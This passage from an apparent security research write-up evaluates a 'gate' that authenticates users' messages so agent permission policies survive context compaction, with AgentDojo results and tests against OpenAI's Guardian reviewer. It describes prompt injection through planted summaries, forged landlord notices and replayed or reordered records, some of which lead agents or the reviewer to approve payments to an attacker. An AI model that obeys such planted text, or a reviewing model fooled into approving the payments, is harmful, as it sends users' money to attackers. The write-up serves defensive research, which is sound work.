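These attacks matter because an agent program may store a session in files that the agent can edit. If an injected agent copies an old payment request into such a file, the request's text and witness are genuine, but the list no longer matches. If the user's messages always stay in storage that the agent cannot write to, the program can keep them in order without the codes.

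The gate protects the permissions that a defence such as Progent derives from the user's words, but it does not lower the high-water mark. The agent still reads a summary that may contain planted text, so a policy that requires a trusted context would keep blocking actions.

### Attacks on the gate

Fei and colleagues reran 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions after compaction, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

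| Basis of the policy | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | The summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| The latest user message | The summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| All user messages, through the gate | The summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| All user messages, through the gate | The summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| All user messages, through the gate | The user's messages without a summary | 1 | 26 |
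| The request, without compaction | The full history | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that succeeded through the gate also succeeded without compaction. In several other sessions, the policy would have permitted the attacker's call because the user's request did not specify the recipient. Even if the 40 sessions were independent, a result of zero would fit a true success rate of up to about 7%.

Moving the summary to a tool result worked almost as well here without the gate, but the gate helps when the latest message is incomplete. In the rent test, the user had given the account number earlier, so a policy based only on the request to pay this month's rent never restricted the recipient. With the gate, the policy blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

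Eight further attacks targeted the gate's records by replaying, reordering, omitting or otherwise altering messages. Each ran on 76 banking transcripts, for 608 trials. The gate passed on either exactly the user's messages or nothing. An attacker who can damage the records can therefore stop the agent from acting, but cannot add a permission. A version of the gate that did not check the number of messages accepted incomplete lists in all 76 transcripts.

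OpenAI has deployed a simpler measure in Codex. Since October 2026, Guardian, a model that reviews actions with side effects, has treated summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues altered a stored summary to claim that the user wanted a payment to the attacker. The earlier version of Guardian then approved 5 of 33 calls, and the new version approved none. A filter that Fei and colleagues built on the same rule matched the gate while the records stayed inside one process, but it accepted old messages replayed through a file.

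The gate's guarantee assumes the agent cannot reach the keys or the message counter, which may require a sandbox if the agent runs code. Like most systems, the gate also treats pasted text as the user's own. Fei and colleagues tested it on replayed sessions and have not yet built it into a working agent product.

### Values the user leaves to a document

The gate can protect an account number only if the user gave one. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the landlord's notice gives, the user's messages don't contain the number, so they can't confirm it whether the notice is genuine or forged. A policy based on those messages alone can either block payments under both the genuine and the forged notice or allow both.

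GPT-5.5 wrote policies from the user's messages. None of them permitted the attacker's account when the user asked to pay the rent, but they did in 13 of 120 cases when the user asked the agent to do as the notice said. Both versions of Guardian approved 2 of 33 payments to the attacker when the user's message left the details to a notice. Here too, only evidence of who wrote the notice could distinguish a genuine one from a forgery.
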